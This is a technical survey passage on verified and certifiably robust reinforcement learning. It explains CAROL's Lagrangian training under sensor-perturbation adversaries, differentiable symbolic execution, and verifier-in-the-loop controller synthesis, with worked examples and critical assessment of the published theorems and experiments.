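CAROL (Certifiably Robust Reinforcement Learning), which Yang and colleagues released in 2023, uses the Lagrangian in nearly its standard form. It trains a policy to earn reward while a verifier bounds how much of that reward the policy could lose to wrong sensor readings. Dual ascent sets the weight on that bound.

The wrong readings come from an imagined adversary between the sensors and the policy. At each step, the adversary may show the policy any state within ε of the true state s in every coordinate. The environment's next state still depends on s, not on the state shown. This covers both deliberate attacks and ordinary sensor noise with a known maximum size.

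The training problem is

minimise L_normal subject to L_symbolic ≤ Δ, where L_symbolic = R_o − R_min

L_normal is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which falls as the policy gets better at its task. R_o is the nominal reward, the total reward over some number of steps when every reading is accurate. R_min is the verifier's lower bound on the total reward over the same steps under any readings the adversary could choose. L_symbolic is therefore an upper bound on how much the adversary can reduce the reward.

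The constraint makes the reward robust, but it doesn't by itself keep the system out of a forbidden region. A delivery robot that crosses a flower bed on every run, whatever its sensors show, can have an L_symbolic of zero, because no false reading lowers its reward. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, object that work on such attacks has focused on total reward, when the attacks often threaten something more fundamental. A designer could include the flower bed in the reward by assigning −1 to each step on it and 0 to every other step. A guaranteed total above −1 would then prove that the robot stays off the flower bed. CAROL's experiments instead use standard walking and running tasks, where the reward comes mostly from moving forward.

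### One round of training

A verifier needs formulas to bound, but a reinforcement-learning environment usually provides none. It only takes the policy's action and returns a state and a reward. CAROL therefore learns a model of the environment and verifies the policy against that model. Each round of training goes as follows.

1. The policy acts in the real environment (in the experiments, a physics simulator), and CAROL fits a neural network to predict the next state and reward from the present state and action.
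2. The policy practises inside this learned model, which produces far more data than the real environment could in the same time.
3. From a state in the practice data, the verifier forms the box of all readings that the adversary could produce. Interval bound propagation turns this into a box of actions. The verifier passes the actions and the true state through the learned model, which gives a box of next states and an interval of rewards, and widens both by ε_E, an estimate of the model's error. It repeats this for the chosen number of steps and adds up the lower ends of the rewards to get R_min.
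4. CAROL computes L_normal from the practice data and takes a gradient step on L_normal + λ(L_symbolic − Δ).
5. It updates λ by dual ascent, with L_symbolic − Δ as the violation.

Steps 3 to 5 repeat many times before the policy returns to the real environment. The first two steps and L_normal come from an existing algorithm, model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). A box takes two numbers per variable, while a state takes one, and Yang and colleagues say CAROL needs about twice as much computation per step as MBPO.

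The noise level ε starts at 10⁻¹² and rises gradually to its full value late in training. This lets the policy learn the task first, as a small starting λ does.

The verifier draws the random part of each action and each transition once and adds the same draw to every point in the box. This is valid only if the randomness does not depend on the state, which Yang and colleagues assume. To certify a finished policy, they run the interval calculation from sampled starting states and average the resulting values of R_min. The proof therefore covers every allowed adversary but only a sample of starting states and random events.

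### A two-step example

Yang and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a point on a line. The point starts at position 1. The policy's action equals the position it reads, and the next position is the current one plus the action plus noise with mean zero. The reward at each step is the position plus the action. The adversary can shift each reading by up to 0.5.

With accurate readings and the noise at its mean, the first action is 1 and the first reward is 2. The point moves to 2, the second action is 2 and the second reward is 4, so the nominal reward is 6. With the adversary, the first reading and the first action both lie in [0.5, 1.5]. The first reward and the new position then both lie in [1.5, 2.5]. The second reading lies in [1, 3], so the second reward lies in [2.5, 5.5]. The total lies in [4, 8], so R_min = 4 and L_symbolic = 2.

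This example assumes the formulas are known. If CAROL had to learn how the point moves and its model could be wrong by 0.1, the verifier would widen the interval for the new position to [1.4, 2.6]. The error would affect the second reward twice, through the position and through the action, so the interval for the total reward would widen to [3.8, 8.2]. L_symbolic would rise to 2.2 even though the policy is unchanged.

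Returning to the exact model, suppose that the limit Δ is 1.5, λ is 1 and the step size η is 0.1. The violation is 0.5, so the update gives

λ ← max(0, 1 + 0.1 × (2 − 1.5)) = 1.05

To see what the multiplier must do, suppose the policy's action is k times the reading, with k between 0 and 1. The original policy has k = 1.

| k | Nominal reward | Guaranteed reward | L_symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
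| 0.79 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.875 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Lowering L_symbolic by one unit reduces nominal reward by two units, so the optimal Lagrange multiplier λ* is 2. While λ is below 2, gradient steps raise k and increase the violation, and λ needs up to 20 updates of this size to reach 2.

The table also shows a weakness in the constraint. Meeting the limit of 1.5 lowers the guaranteed reward from 4 to 3.5, because L_symbolic measures the gap between two rewards and the policy can close the gap by lowering the higher one. At the extreme, a policy that ignores its sensors is perfectly robust but gets a reward of 2, half of what the original policy is guaranteed under attack. Yang and colleagues describe their aim as keeping the worst-case reward above a threshold. A constraint such as R_min ≥ 4 would enforce that directly, and the original policy would already satisfy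 it.

The example also makes interval arithmetic look more accurate than it often is. Position and action enter every formula with a plus sign, so nothing cancels, and an adversary can reach the lower bound of 4 by shifting both readings down by 0.5. If the policy instead pulls the point back, with an action of −0.5 times the reading, the terms partly cancel, as they do on the cart, and the bound becomes loose. The nominal reward is 0.75 and the true worst case is 0.125, but the interval bound is −0.125. L_symbolic is then 0.875, although the adversary can reduce the reward by at most 0.625, and the penalty weighted by λ includes the difference.

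### Model error inside the certificate

A proof about a learned model is of little use unless it says something about the real environment. Theorem 1 makes the connection. Let R be the policy's true expected reward under the strongest allowed adversary, R̂# the average of N sampled values of the lower bound R#, and T the horizon. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R ≥ R̂# − √(Var[R#] / (δN)) − (1 − (1 − δ_E)^T) · C

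The first deduction allows for the chance that the sampled runs are unrepresentative. With 25 starting states and 95% confidence, it comes to 0.89 standard deviations of R#.

The other deduction accounts for errors in the model. At each step, the model's prediction differs from the real next state by more than ε_E with probability at most δ_E. The boxes are guaranteed to contain the real run only if no prediction is off by more than ε_E. By the theorem, this holds for all T steps with probability at least (1 − δ_E)^T. The main experiments use δ_E = 0.1. Over ten steps, this lower bound is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the deduction is about 0.65C. Over 20 steps, it is about 0.88C.

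C limits how far the certified reward can exceed the true one when the boxes miss the real run. In a second version of the theorem, for deterministic environments with discrete states and actions, C is T times the range of the reward at one step. If each reward lies between 0 and 1 and the horizon is ten steps, C is 10 and the deduction is 6.5. A policy with a perfect certified score of 10 would then be guaranteed only 3.5 in the real environment, even before the allowance for sampling.

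For continuous states, C also depends on how errors compound. Suppose that one step can multiply an existing error in the state by a factor x. The whole deduction, with δ_E = 0.1, is then the following multiple of the reward error that a single bad prediction can cause:

| Factor x | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 4.1 | 29 | 167 |
| 2 | 11 | 660 | about 921,000 |

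The published formula for x appears to give too small a value. It multiplies the model's sensitivity to its inputs, L_E, by the policy's sensitivity to the state, L_π, which accounts for errors that pass through the policy's action but not for those that pass directly from one state to the next. A policy that ignores its sensors has L_π = 0, so the formula implies that earlier errors disappear at every step. But in the two-step example's environment, where the next position is the old one plus the action, a model that is wrong by 0.1 in the same direction at each step is wrong by 1 after ten steps. Replacing L_E·L_π with L_E(1 + L_π) fixes this step of the proof, and the theorem keeps its form with a larger C.

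In practice, nobody can compute C for a simulated robot, because it includes the model's largest error over all states and actions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that measuring this error "poses significant challenges". They estimate ε_E as the 90th percentile of the errors on states visited by a set of random policies. A robot under a random policy mostly twitches or falls over, so it visits different states from a trained runner, and the true share of errors above the estimate could be higher or lower than 10%. The certified rewards in the experiments are the averages R̂#, without either of the theorem's deductions.

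A smaller δ_E would shrink the final deduction. For a 95% chance that the boxes hold for ten steps, δ_E has to be about 0.005. But lowering δ_E requires a larger ε_E, which widens the boxes at every step, so model error lowers the guarantee whether δ_E is large or small.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Theorem 2 concerns training. It assumes that at least one policy meets the limit on L_symbolic, and considers an exact solution of the problem

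min over policies of max over λ ≥ 0 of [L_normal + λ(L_symbolic − Δ)]

According to the theorem, this solution meets the limit, and no other policy within the limit has a lower L_normal. The proof is short. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough λ makes the expression in brackets bigger than its value for any policy within the limit, so that policy cannot be the minimum. If a policy is within the limit, the best λ is zero and only L_normal remains.

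The argument is sound and needs no assumption about convexity or duality, but it doesn't show that training reaches the solution. Yang and colleagues claim more when they write that the algorithm "converges to a policy that passes the check". For the cart with only two motor settings, for example, the exact solution is the provable setting, 0.6, as the theorem requires, but dual ascent switches between 0.6 and 1 forever.

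Yang and colleagues cite *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (2019) for the procedure itself. In that paper, Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues train language-processing networks under logical rules. Their theorem guarantees convergence only to a local solution, one that small changes cannot improve, and only if the number of weight updates between successive updates of λ keeps growing, which gives the network more and more time to adapt to each new value of λ. CAROL updates the weights once per update of λ, so the theorem does not apply to it.

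CAROL's convergence has to be checked by experiment, and *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (2020) has a similar gap between theory and practice. It bounds the error of a method that trains the network almost to its optimum between multiplier updates. In the paper's words, this guarantee "no longer holds" if network and multiplier updates alternate, although alternating them at different speeds gave good results in its experiments.

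### Reward with and without an attack

Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine: the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d and HalfCheetah, and the four-legged Ant. The most informative comparison is with MBPO, which is CAROL without the verified loss. The other two baselines build on proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and use bound propagation in training. SA-PPO limits how far a false reading can change the action at a single step, and RADIAL-PPO trains on a bound on its one-step loss.

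The attack in these tests searches the allowed readings for the one that changes the policy's action the most. The table gives the average total reward over 100 episodes, first with accurate readings and then under attack. The size of the attack is next to each robot's name.

| Robot | MBPO | CAROL | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3246 → 2874 | 3290 → 3201 | 3424 → 3214 | 3547 → 3100 |
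| Walker2d (0.05) | 3816 → 3617 | 3784 → 3774 | 4272 → 4444 | 2935 → 3023 |
| HalfCheetah (0.075) | 7706 → 2315 | 5822 → 3962 | 3194 → 3232 | 3687 → 3410 |
| Ant (0.05) | 4052 → 406 | 5697 → 5362 | 5369 → 5327 | 4694 → 4479 |

On HalfCheetah, adding the verified loss lowers the nominal reward by 24% and raises the reward under attack by 71%, which is the expected trade-off. The size of the drop is uncertain, because CAROL's nominal reward on this robot has a standard deviation of 2,402, compared with 710 for MBPO.

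On Ant, CAROL earns 41% more than MBPO even with accurate readings, and 13 times as much under attack. A penalty cannot improve on the best unconstrained policy, so MBPO must have stopped well short of it. Limiting the policy's sensitivity to its inputs may have made training on Ant more stable. On Hopper and Walker2d, the two methods earn almost equal rewards with accurate readings, and CAROL does modestly better under attack.

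CAROL's results against the two PPO methods are mixed. CAROL is ahead on HalfCheetah, but much of that lead comes from MBPO, which gets twice the reward of either PPO method there when readings are accurate. SA-PPO is clearly ahead on Walker2d, and it and CAROL are nearly level under attack on Hopper and Ant. A designer who wanted only resistance to this attack could get most of it from SA-PPO, without a learned environment model.

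On Walker2d, SA-PPO's average reward was higher under attack than without it. A worst-case adversary can never raise the expected reward, because it could always leave the readings unchanged. Either the attack was weak or the difference is due to chance, and in both cases the reward of 4444 is weak evidence of SA-PPO's true worst case.

### How far the certificates reach

CAROL's certified reward per step was higher than MBPO's. Yang and colleagues trained CAROL with interval arithmetic but computed the certified reward with CROWN, averaging over 25 starting states. The PPO methods have no environment model of their own, so to include them in the comparison, Yang and colleagues trained five extra models on data from random policies and certified every method's policies against those. CAROL's bounds were slightly lower than with its own model but still consistently better than the other methods'.

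These certificates cover much less noise than the attack tests. Training and attacks used an ε of 0.05 or 0.075, but certification used 1/255, or about 0.004, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Yang and colleagues chose the small value because tight bounds over many steps are hard to get. The certificates therefore don't guarantee the rewards measured under attack. For HalfCheetah at 0.075, 3962 is the reward under one attack, and there is no proof that a better attack wouldn't lower it.

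The horizon is also short. The certified reward is no longer good at 10 steps on Ant and at 20 on HalfCheetah, while an episode in these environments can last 1,000 steps. The useful bounds on these two robots therefore cover at most 2% of a full episode. Yang and colleagues describe CAROL as the first framework with certifiable robustness at the level of whole episodes, and it does bound a total over many steps, whereas SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO bound one step at a time.

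One reason is that the verifier's bounds grow looser. Model error seems to matter less. When Yang and colleagues set ε_E to zero, the certified rewards rose and Walker2d got reasonable bounds over longer horizons, but the overall pattern and the ranking of the methods hardly changed. For individual runs, they also plotted the certified bound next to the reward under attack from the same starting state. The bound was always lower, as it should be, and the gap widened with the horizon. The wider gap could mean that the bound had become looser or that the attack fell further short of the true worst case.

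The training loss probably contributes too. In all the experiments, CAROL computed L_symbolic over a single step. A one-step loss measures how much a false reading can change the immediate reward, but not the damage that the resulting state does later. In the two-step example, the loss over the first step alone is 0.5, a quarter of its value over both steps. A policy can therefore meet the limit in training and still have a poor bound at ten steps. Theorem 2 does not rule this out, because its L_symbolic is the one used in training. A loss computed over more steps would include the later damage, but interval bounds over many steps may be too loose to give a useful gradient. Yang and colleagues write that future work mainly needs tighter verifiers that remain fast and differentiable.

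The public code, *CAROL*, includes a trained Hopper policy, its environment models and the scripts that certify and attack it, so readers can check part of this themselves.

### Later work on certified reward

Much of the later research on certified reward avoids the learned model by using randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the policy's observations. The noise makes it harder to distinguish a true observation from a slightly false one, so statistics from sampled runs can give a lower bound on the reward under attack. The bound applies to the policy with the noise added, and it holds with high probability rather than certainty. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) brings this method into training, with a loss that encourages the policy to tolerate larger disturbances while it learns the task.

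Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, improve smoothed bounds in a different way, by training the policy to avoid variable returns. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified reward, especially against larger disturbances, but too much made the policies overly cautious and lowered it again. Their adversary has a single budget for the whole run, whereas CAROL's can use its full ε at every step. They call their work the "first effort to enhance the robust certificates of RL policies", but CAROL's loss was built for that purpose three years earlier.

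The most direct criticism of CAROL concerns its learned model. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024) say that evaluation with learned probabilistic models, like attacks and smoothing, gives empirical or probabilistic bounds rather than formal proof. They also train on sets of readings, but they verify only systems whose equations they know, such as a pendulum and a simplified drone. Their training method kept policies for these systems verifiable under disturbances up to nine times larger than standard training did. For MuJoCo robots, they report only results under attack and say that a provable lower bound on the return is "currently out of reach".

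That statement is compatible with CAROL's certificates if the certificates are read as proofs about a learned network that has a statistical link to the simulator. Even known equations may not match a physical robot. For this problem, Wendl and colleagues point to reachset conformance, which fits a model so that its reachable sets contain every measurement taken from the real system. The sets then include the errors already observed, but the robot's behavior in unmeasured conditions remains uncertain.

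## Training when the program or the verifier has no gradient

CAROL can pass a gradient through its verifier because only networks and simple arithmetic lie between the policy's weights and the bound. But many controllers combine networks with ordinary code. A thermostat, for example, may use an if-statement to run one network while the heater is on and another while it is off. Many verifiers are also separate tools that return a reachable set, or just a yes or no, with no derivative.

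### Why an if-statement blocks the gradient

Yang and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Safe Neurosymbolic Learning with Differentiable Symbolic Execution*, illustrate the problem with a short program. It takes an input x between −5 and 5, and a network computes y from x. If y ≤ 1, the program sets z to x + 10; otherwise, it sets z to x − 5. The program is safe if the final value of z is at most 1.

The program fails when y ≤ 1, because z is then at least 5, and passes when y > 1, because z is then at most 0. Training therefore has to push y above 1 for every x. But the weights affect z only through the choice of branch. For almost every x, a small change in the weights does not change z, so the derivative of z with respect to the weights is zero. At the few points where the branch flips, z jumps by 15 and has no derivative.

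Interval arithmetic has the same problem. If the verifier bounds y between −2 and 2, both branches are possible, and a sound verifier usually joins their results, [5, 15] and [−10, 0], into the single interval [−10, 15]. The upper end comes from x + 10 and stays at 15 until the whole range of y is above 1, so until then a loss built on this bound is large but flat.

One remedy is to run both branches and blend their outputs, with weights that depend on the condition. *Compiling to linear neurons* (2025) uses such a "soft branching conditional" to obtain a gradient. Blending suits code that the designer can change, such as the controller's own rules. It is less suitable when the branch describes the environment, because a proof about a blended environment doesn't cover the real one.

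### A probability for each path

Yang and Chaudhuri's Differentiable Symbolic Execution (DSE) keeps the program unchanged and has the verifier choose branches at random. Symbolic execution runs a program on sets of values and follows each branch separately. In the example, the part of y's range from −2 to 1 goes to the unsafe branch and the part from 1 to 2 goes to the safe one. DSE picks each branch with probability equal to its share of the range, which is 0.75 for the unsafe branch and 0.25 for the safe one. The ends of the range depend on the network's weights, so the probabilities can be differentiated with respect to those weights.

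The loss that DSE is meant to reduce is

C(θ) = max over starting states of [Unsafe(s₀) + Unsafe(s₁) + …]

where Unsafe(s) is zero if state s is safe and positive otherwise. C(θ) is zero exactly when every run is safe. Since C may jump as θ changes, DSE replaces it with an average over the random paths:

C#(θ) = E[Unsafe(path)]

Each path now carries boxes instead of single states. A box that overlaps the safe region gets a score equal to the share of its volume outside that region. A box entirely outside scores 1 plus the distance from its nearest point to the safe region. In the example, the nearest point of the box [5, 15] is 4 away from the limit, so the box scores 1 + 4 = 5, and C# is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75.

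The true worst case can be much larger, since x = 5 can lead to z = 15, which is 14 over the limit. C# is therefore not an upper bound on the true loss, unlike the verified losses in earlier sections. However, if the exact average is zero, the program is still provably safe.

The gradient has two terms:

∇C# = E[∇Unsafe(path)] + E[Unsafe(path) · ∇log p(path)]

Here p(path) is the probability of the path. During gradient descent, the term with ∇Unsafe makes the outcome of each path safer, and the term with ∇log p makes unsafe paths less likely. The ∇log p term extends REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method for estimating the derivative of an average from samples.

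In the example only the ∇log p term matters, because z does not depend on the weights once the branch is fixed. Suppose training adds a constant b to the network's output, so that y lies in [−2 + b, 2 + b]. The probability of the unsafe branch is then (3 − b)/4, and

C# = 3.75 − 1.25b

The loss, which was flat before, now falls by 1.25 for each unit increase in b until b passes 3 and the unsafe branch becomes unreachable.

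DSE samples paths because most programs have too many to list. Yang and Chaudhuri's thermostat program takes one of two branches at each of 20 steps, which gives about a million possible paths. DSE draws 50 of them for each starting box.

### The game over λ

The full problem is to minimise Q(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ 0. Q measures how closely the network imitates a set of demonstrations, so DSE fits data and does not maximise reward. CAROL, from the same research group a year later, replaces Q with a reinforcement-learning loss.

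Yang and Chaudhuri treat the constrained problem as a game between a player who chooses programs to minimise Q + λC# and a player who chooses λ, up to a cap, to maximise it. Each round has four steps.

1. Train a network for the current λ.
2. Form a mixture that picks at random among all the networks trained so far, and average the values of λ used so far.
3. Compute how much the two players together could still gain by changing their choices.
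4. Stop if this gain is below a tolerance, and otherwise update λ.

The final answer is the single network with the largest share of the mixture.

Mixing closed the duality gap for the two-setting cart when the constraint was an average, but not when a proof had to cover both settings. This difference disappears when the limit is zero, because C# is never negative and so can average zero over the mixture only if it is zero for every network in it. If the average is even slightly above zero, one network can still have a large loss. In an even mixture of 100 networks, for example, the average is 0.05 if 99 have no loss and one has a loss of 5, and the final step could select that one.

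The experiments are weak evidence about the game, because the paper's training details give the loss as Q + C#, which is equivalent to fixing λ at 1. Like the clipped penalty, though, C# stops affecting training once the program is safe.

### What DSE proved, compared with DIFFAI+

The main comparison is with DIFFAI, a 2018 method that trains single networks on a verifier's bound. Yang and Chaudhuri's extension to programs with branches, DIFFAI+, joins the branches into one interval, as in the example above, and splits the starting set into 100 pieces to tighten the bounds.

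They first trained both methods on five tiny programs, using three network sizes and only the safety loss. Each score is a provably safe portion, which is the share of the program's symbolic paths that a final check proves safe.

| Role of the network's output | DIFFAI+ | DSE |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the branch; each branch sets a constant | 0 | 1.00 |
| Chooses the branch; the result also depends on the input | 0 | 0.70–0.78 |
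| Also sets the result, and training can make its branch safe | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Also sets the result, but the unsafe branch has a local minimum | 0–0.58 | 0.76–0.97 |
| Also sets the result, but the other branch is always unsafe | 0 | 1.00 |

DIFFAI+ succeeds only when training does not have to move the program from one branch to another. In the program with a local minimum, z is 1 if y ≤ −1 and 2 + y² otherwise, and z must not exceed 1. Reducing 2 + y² drives y to 0, where z is still 2, instead of to −1, where the safe branch starts. Some DSE runs also got stuck there. Yang and Chaudhuri attribute the 0.58 for DIFFAI+ to lucky starting weights.

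The larger tests are closer to control problems. A thermostat has to keep a room between 55 and 83 degrees for 20 steps, an aircraft has to stay clear of another for 15 steps, and two vehicles have to drive around a track for 20 steps without hitting the walls or each other. The table also gives the data loss, which measures how badly the networks imitate demonstrations they have not seen.

| Task | Training examples | Safe portion, DIFFAI+ | Safe portion, DSE | Data loss, DIFFAI+ | Data loss, DSE |
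|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 200 | 0.28 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Thermostat | 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Aircraft | 150 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Aircraft | 7,500 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Racetrack | 200 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Racetrack | 10,000 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The racetrack experiment is the best argument for a safety loss. Its demonstrations come from a planner that avoids walls but ignores the other vehicle, so no amount of this data can teach the networks to avoid each other. DSE learns this from the safety loss, which barely worsens its imitation of the demonstrations. Even when 49% of the aircraft data was unsafe, DSE reached a safe portion of 1.00, while imitation alone reached 0.32 with 150 examples and 0 with 7,500.

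The trade-off between safety and data loss was larger on Cartpole, where a cart balances a pole and has to stay within 0.1 of the centre for ten steps. DSE's data loss rose as the provably safe portion grew. In a variant that limits the pole's angle, for example, imitation alone had a data loss of 0.14 and a provably safe portion of 0.67, while DSE had 0.18 and 0.78. All 100 simulated runs were safe under either method, so DSE's higher data loss came with a larger provably safe portion but no visible change in behaviour. The unproved paths may contain rare failures, or the interval bounds may be too loose to rule them out.

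DSE took under an hour to train on the thermostat, under 90 minutes on the aircraft and about 13 hours on the racetrack, somewhat less than DIFFAI+ in each case. The networks in these three programs have fewer than 9,000 weights. On the tiny programs, DSE trained networks with over two million weights in about 22 seconds, so a program's branches and steps limit the method more than network size does.

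### A sampled loss of zero, and what proves the program safe

DSE computes its loss from sampled paths, which may not include an unsafe one. In the short example, if b has reached 2.9, the unsafe branch has a probability of 0.025, so 50 samples miss it 28% of the time. The training loss and its gradient are then zero, although the program can still fail.

This happened in the second of the tiny programs. Training settled at a sampled loss of 0.0, but the final check proved only 70% to 78% of the paths safe. The Cartpole variant with the angle limit also had a training loss of zero and a safe portion of 0.78.

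The final check splits the starting set into 10,000 boxes (160,000 for Cartpole) and, instead of sampling, covers every path from each box with sound interval bounds. It proves the program safe for the whole starting set only if all of these paths pass, so a portion of 0.99 is not enough.

Tighter bounds make the final check stronger, but they can make training harder. If the whole range of y falls in the unsafe branch, that branch has probability 1 with zero gradient, so DSE gets stuck. On the two tiny programs where the network only chooses the branch, every untrained network sent all inputs to the unsafe branch. DSE still got the networks out of that branch, presumably because its loose interval bounds extended past the true outputs and gave the safe branch some probability.

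Yang and Chaudhuri saw the opposite when they narrowed the thermostat's starting range from [60, 64] to [60, 60.1]. With 200 examples, DSE proved only a third of the paths safe, no more than imitation alone. Doubling the thermostat's run to 40 steps had a similar effect, and the safe portion was 0.36 with 200 examples and 0.99 with 10,000. They also say that DSE works with convolutional networks, but their table for this exactly repeats the results for the narrow starting range, so the claim lacks support.

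### Running the verifier on nearby controllers

DSE needs a verifier that its designers can modify. When they can't modify it, training can treat the verifier as a black box and estimate the slope by running it with slightly different parameters. On the one-step cart with a push of 0.85, the interval bound is 1.15 if the push rises by 0.1 and 0.95 if it falls by 0.1. The bounds differ by 0.2 and the pushes differ by 0.2, so the slope is 1, the same value automatic differentiation would give.

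*Verification in the Loop* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) trains controllers this way with ReachNN, a verifier that replaces a neural controller with a polynomial plus an error margin. The controller has to avoid an unsafe region and reach a goal. For each update, the method shifts the controller's weights by a small random amount in both directions, runs ReachNN on both versions, and measures the resulting reachable sets. The safety measure is the squared distance between the reachable set and the unsafe region, or minus the size of their overlap if they meet. A similar measure covers the goal. A fixed weight balances the two measures, and there is no separate reward.

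In the first test, one car followed another. The system had two state variables, and its linear controller had two weights. The reachable sets of a linear system are easy to compute, so training didn't need ReachNN, and it took about 60 updates. The resulting controller was proved safe over 50 steps. DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning method, took about 13,600 iterations and produced a controller that was safe in 99.8% of 500 simulated runs, but the verifier could neither prove nor disprove its safety.

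The other test was the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables, controlled by a network with two hidden neurons. Training again produced a proof, this time over 15 steps. In one version, the proof that the system reaches the goal covered only 60% of the starting set. Each update took 86 seconds with the verifier's looser settings and 115 seconds with tighter ones, but the tighter settings needed about 40 updates instead of 55, so the total was a little under 80 minutes either way.

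These controllers are small because a random shift of n weights captures, on average, only 1/n of the squared length of the gradient, so larger networks need more verifier runs for an equally good estimate. The approach also fails when the bounds are very loose. Wang and colleagues found that a neural controller for the car over 75 steps made the reachable set so large that shifting the weights might not change it. They avoided this by using a network for the first six steps and a linear controller for the next 50.

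If the verifier's output goes into the reward instead, as in the network controller Canopy, ordinary reinforcement learning can use it without differentiating the verifier.

### Marvel and controllers written as short programs

Verification is much faster when the controller is a short program instead of a network. Marvel, from *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* (2022), trains such programs by minimizing a loss that approximates the worst safety violation over sets of states. The abstract of *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) describes a system called VEL in nearly the same words, so VEL appears to be Marvel under a new name. The details below are for VEL.

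A typical controller has one condition and two linear rules. For the oscillator, it tests whether 28.33x₁ + 4.23x₂ + 4.16 is at least zero. If so, the action is 6.79x₁ − 8.56x₂ + 0.35; otherwise, it is 11.01x₁ − 13.50x₂ + 8.71. VEL blends the two rules smoothly near the boundary. The verifier, Flow\*, analyses the blended formula, so the proof covers the blended controller.

Training starts from a program that ordinary reinforcement learning has already taught to do the task. Flow\* then computes a set of states for each time interval, including the moments between the controller's actions. The loss is the largest violation found anywhere in these sets:

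loss = max(distance outside the goal at the end, worst safety violation at any step)

For a limit such as "x is at most 1", the violation is the amount by which the set's upper end exceeds 1. If two conditions must both hold, VEL takes the larger violation, and if either is enough, it takes the smaller. Unlike C#, this loss covers every state in the sets, so a loss of zero proves that the conditions hold, and training needs no separate final check.

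Flow\* has no gradient either, so VEL estimates one from N random shifts of the controller's parameters:

gradient ≈ average over k of [(loss(θ + νωₖ) − loss(θ − νωₖ)) / ν] · ωₖ

Here ωₖ is a random direction and ν is a small step. Averaging over several directions reduces the noise, but each direction requires two verifier runs.

Wang and Zhu obtained proofs on all 14 of their benchmarks. Among the largest is a cruise-control system with at least five state variables. Seven of the starting programs passed without training, and the other seven needed between 2 and 196 seconds in the training loop. Wang and Zhu warn that training can settle at a loss above zero, but the loss reliably reached zero across five random seeds on the six benchmarks whose training curves they plot.

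VEL and *Verification in the Loop* can be compared directly on the oscillator, because both use the same starting set, unsafe region and goal. VEL took about 26 seconds, while *Verification in the Loop* took over an hour, and VEL's proof covers 120 steps of 0.05 seconds instead of 15 steps of 0.1 seconds. The 26 seconds exclude VEL's initial reinforcement learning, which explains part of the difference in time. Most of the rest is probably due to the controller. Wang and Zhu report that ReachNN\* and Verisig, two verifiers for neural controllers, each took more than 100 seconds to check a small network once on this system. Flow\* checked VEL's finished program in 1.7 seconds.

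VEL also proves that the oscillator stays safe forever by showing that every run that starts in the goal region stays safe and ends the episode back in that region. Wang and Zhu's *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks* builds on this idea by training a separate policy for each part of a long task and verifying that the parts fit together.

VEL ignores reward once the verification loop starts. It lowers the violation until it reaches zero, and nothing preserves the controller's performance on anything the specification leaves out. This is equivalent to setting λ to infinity in the Lagrangian. The experiments include proofs and running times but not how much the changes reduced reward.

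### When the verifier returns a counterexample

Some verifiers either confirm the property or return one input that breaks it, so they give no set to measure. *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) uses one such verifier, Marabou. It trains the controller and its certificate to zero loss on sampled points, then uses Marabou to search for a counterexample. If Marabou finds one, the method adds several points near it to the training data and trains again. This repeats until Marabou finds no counterexample, which proves the property.

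This loop needs a verifier whose counterexamples are real. If the verifier over-approximates, a proof may fail only because of states that can never occur, which leaves no failing run to learn from. Wang and Zhu give this as their main reason for training on the verifier's sets, since shrinking those sets helps the proof whether or not the violation was real. The two approaches can be combined. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) recommends training on that verifier's differentiable bounds and suggests adding a loss on counterexamples as an extra safeguard.

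### Differentiating the search for a certificate

A barrier function is a certificate that proves safety for all time without computing any reachable sets. It is a function B of the state that satisfies three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Along any motion of the system, B changes at a rate of at most κB, for some constant κ.

The last condition keeps B at or below B(0)e^(κt) at time t. Since B starts at or below zero, it never becomes positive, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

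For a fixed controller, a convex optimisation program can search for B among polynomials of a chosen degree. But if no such polynomial exists, the program only reports failure, which doesn't show how to improve the controller. *Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) therefore adds a slack variable c, which loosens all the conditions by the same amount, and finds the smallest c that makes them solvable. This minimum, c\*, is zero when a certificate exists and otherwise measures how far the controller is from having one.

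This gives two nested problems, a structure known as bilevel optimisation. The inner one finds B and c\* for the current controller, and the outer one changes the controller to maximise

expected return − λ(c\*)²

The solution of a convex program usually changes smoothly with its inputs, and existing software can compute the derivative. The method can therefore compute how c\* changes with each controller parameter and combine that derivative with the gradient of the return. It raises λ after every iteration and stops when c\* is zero.

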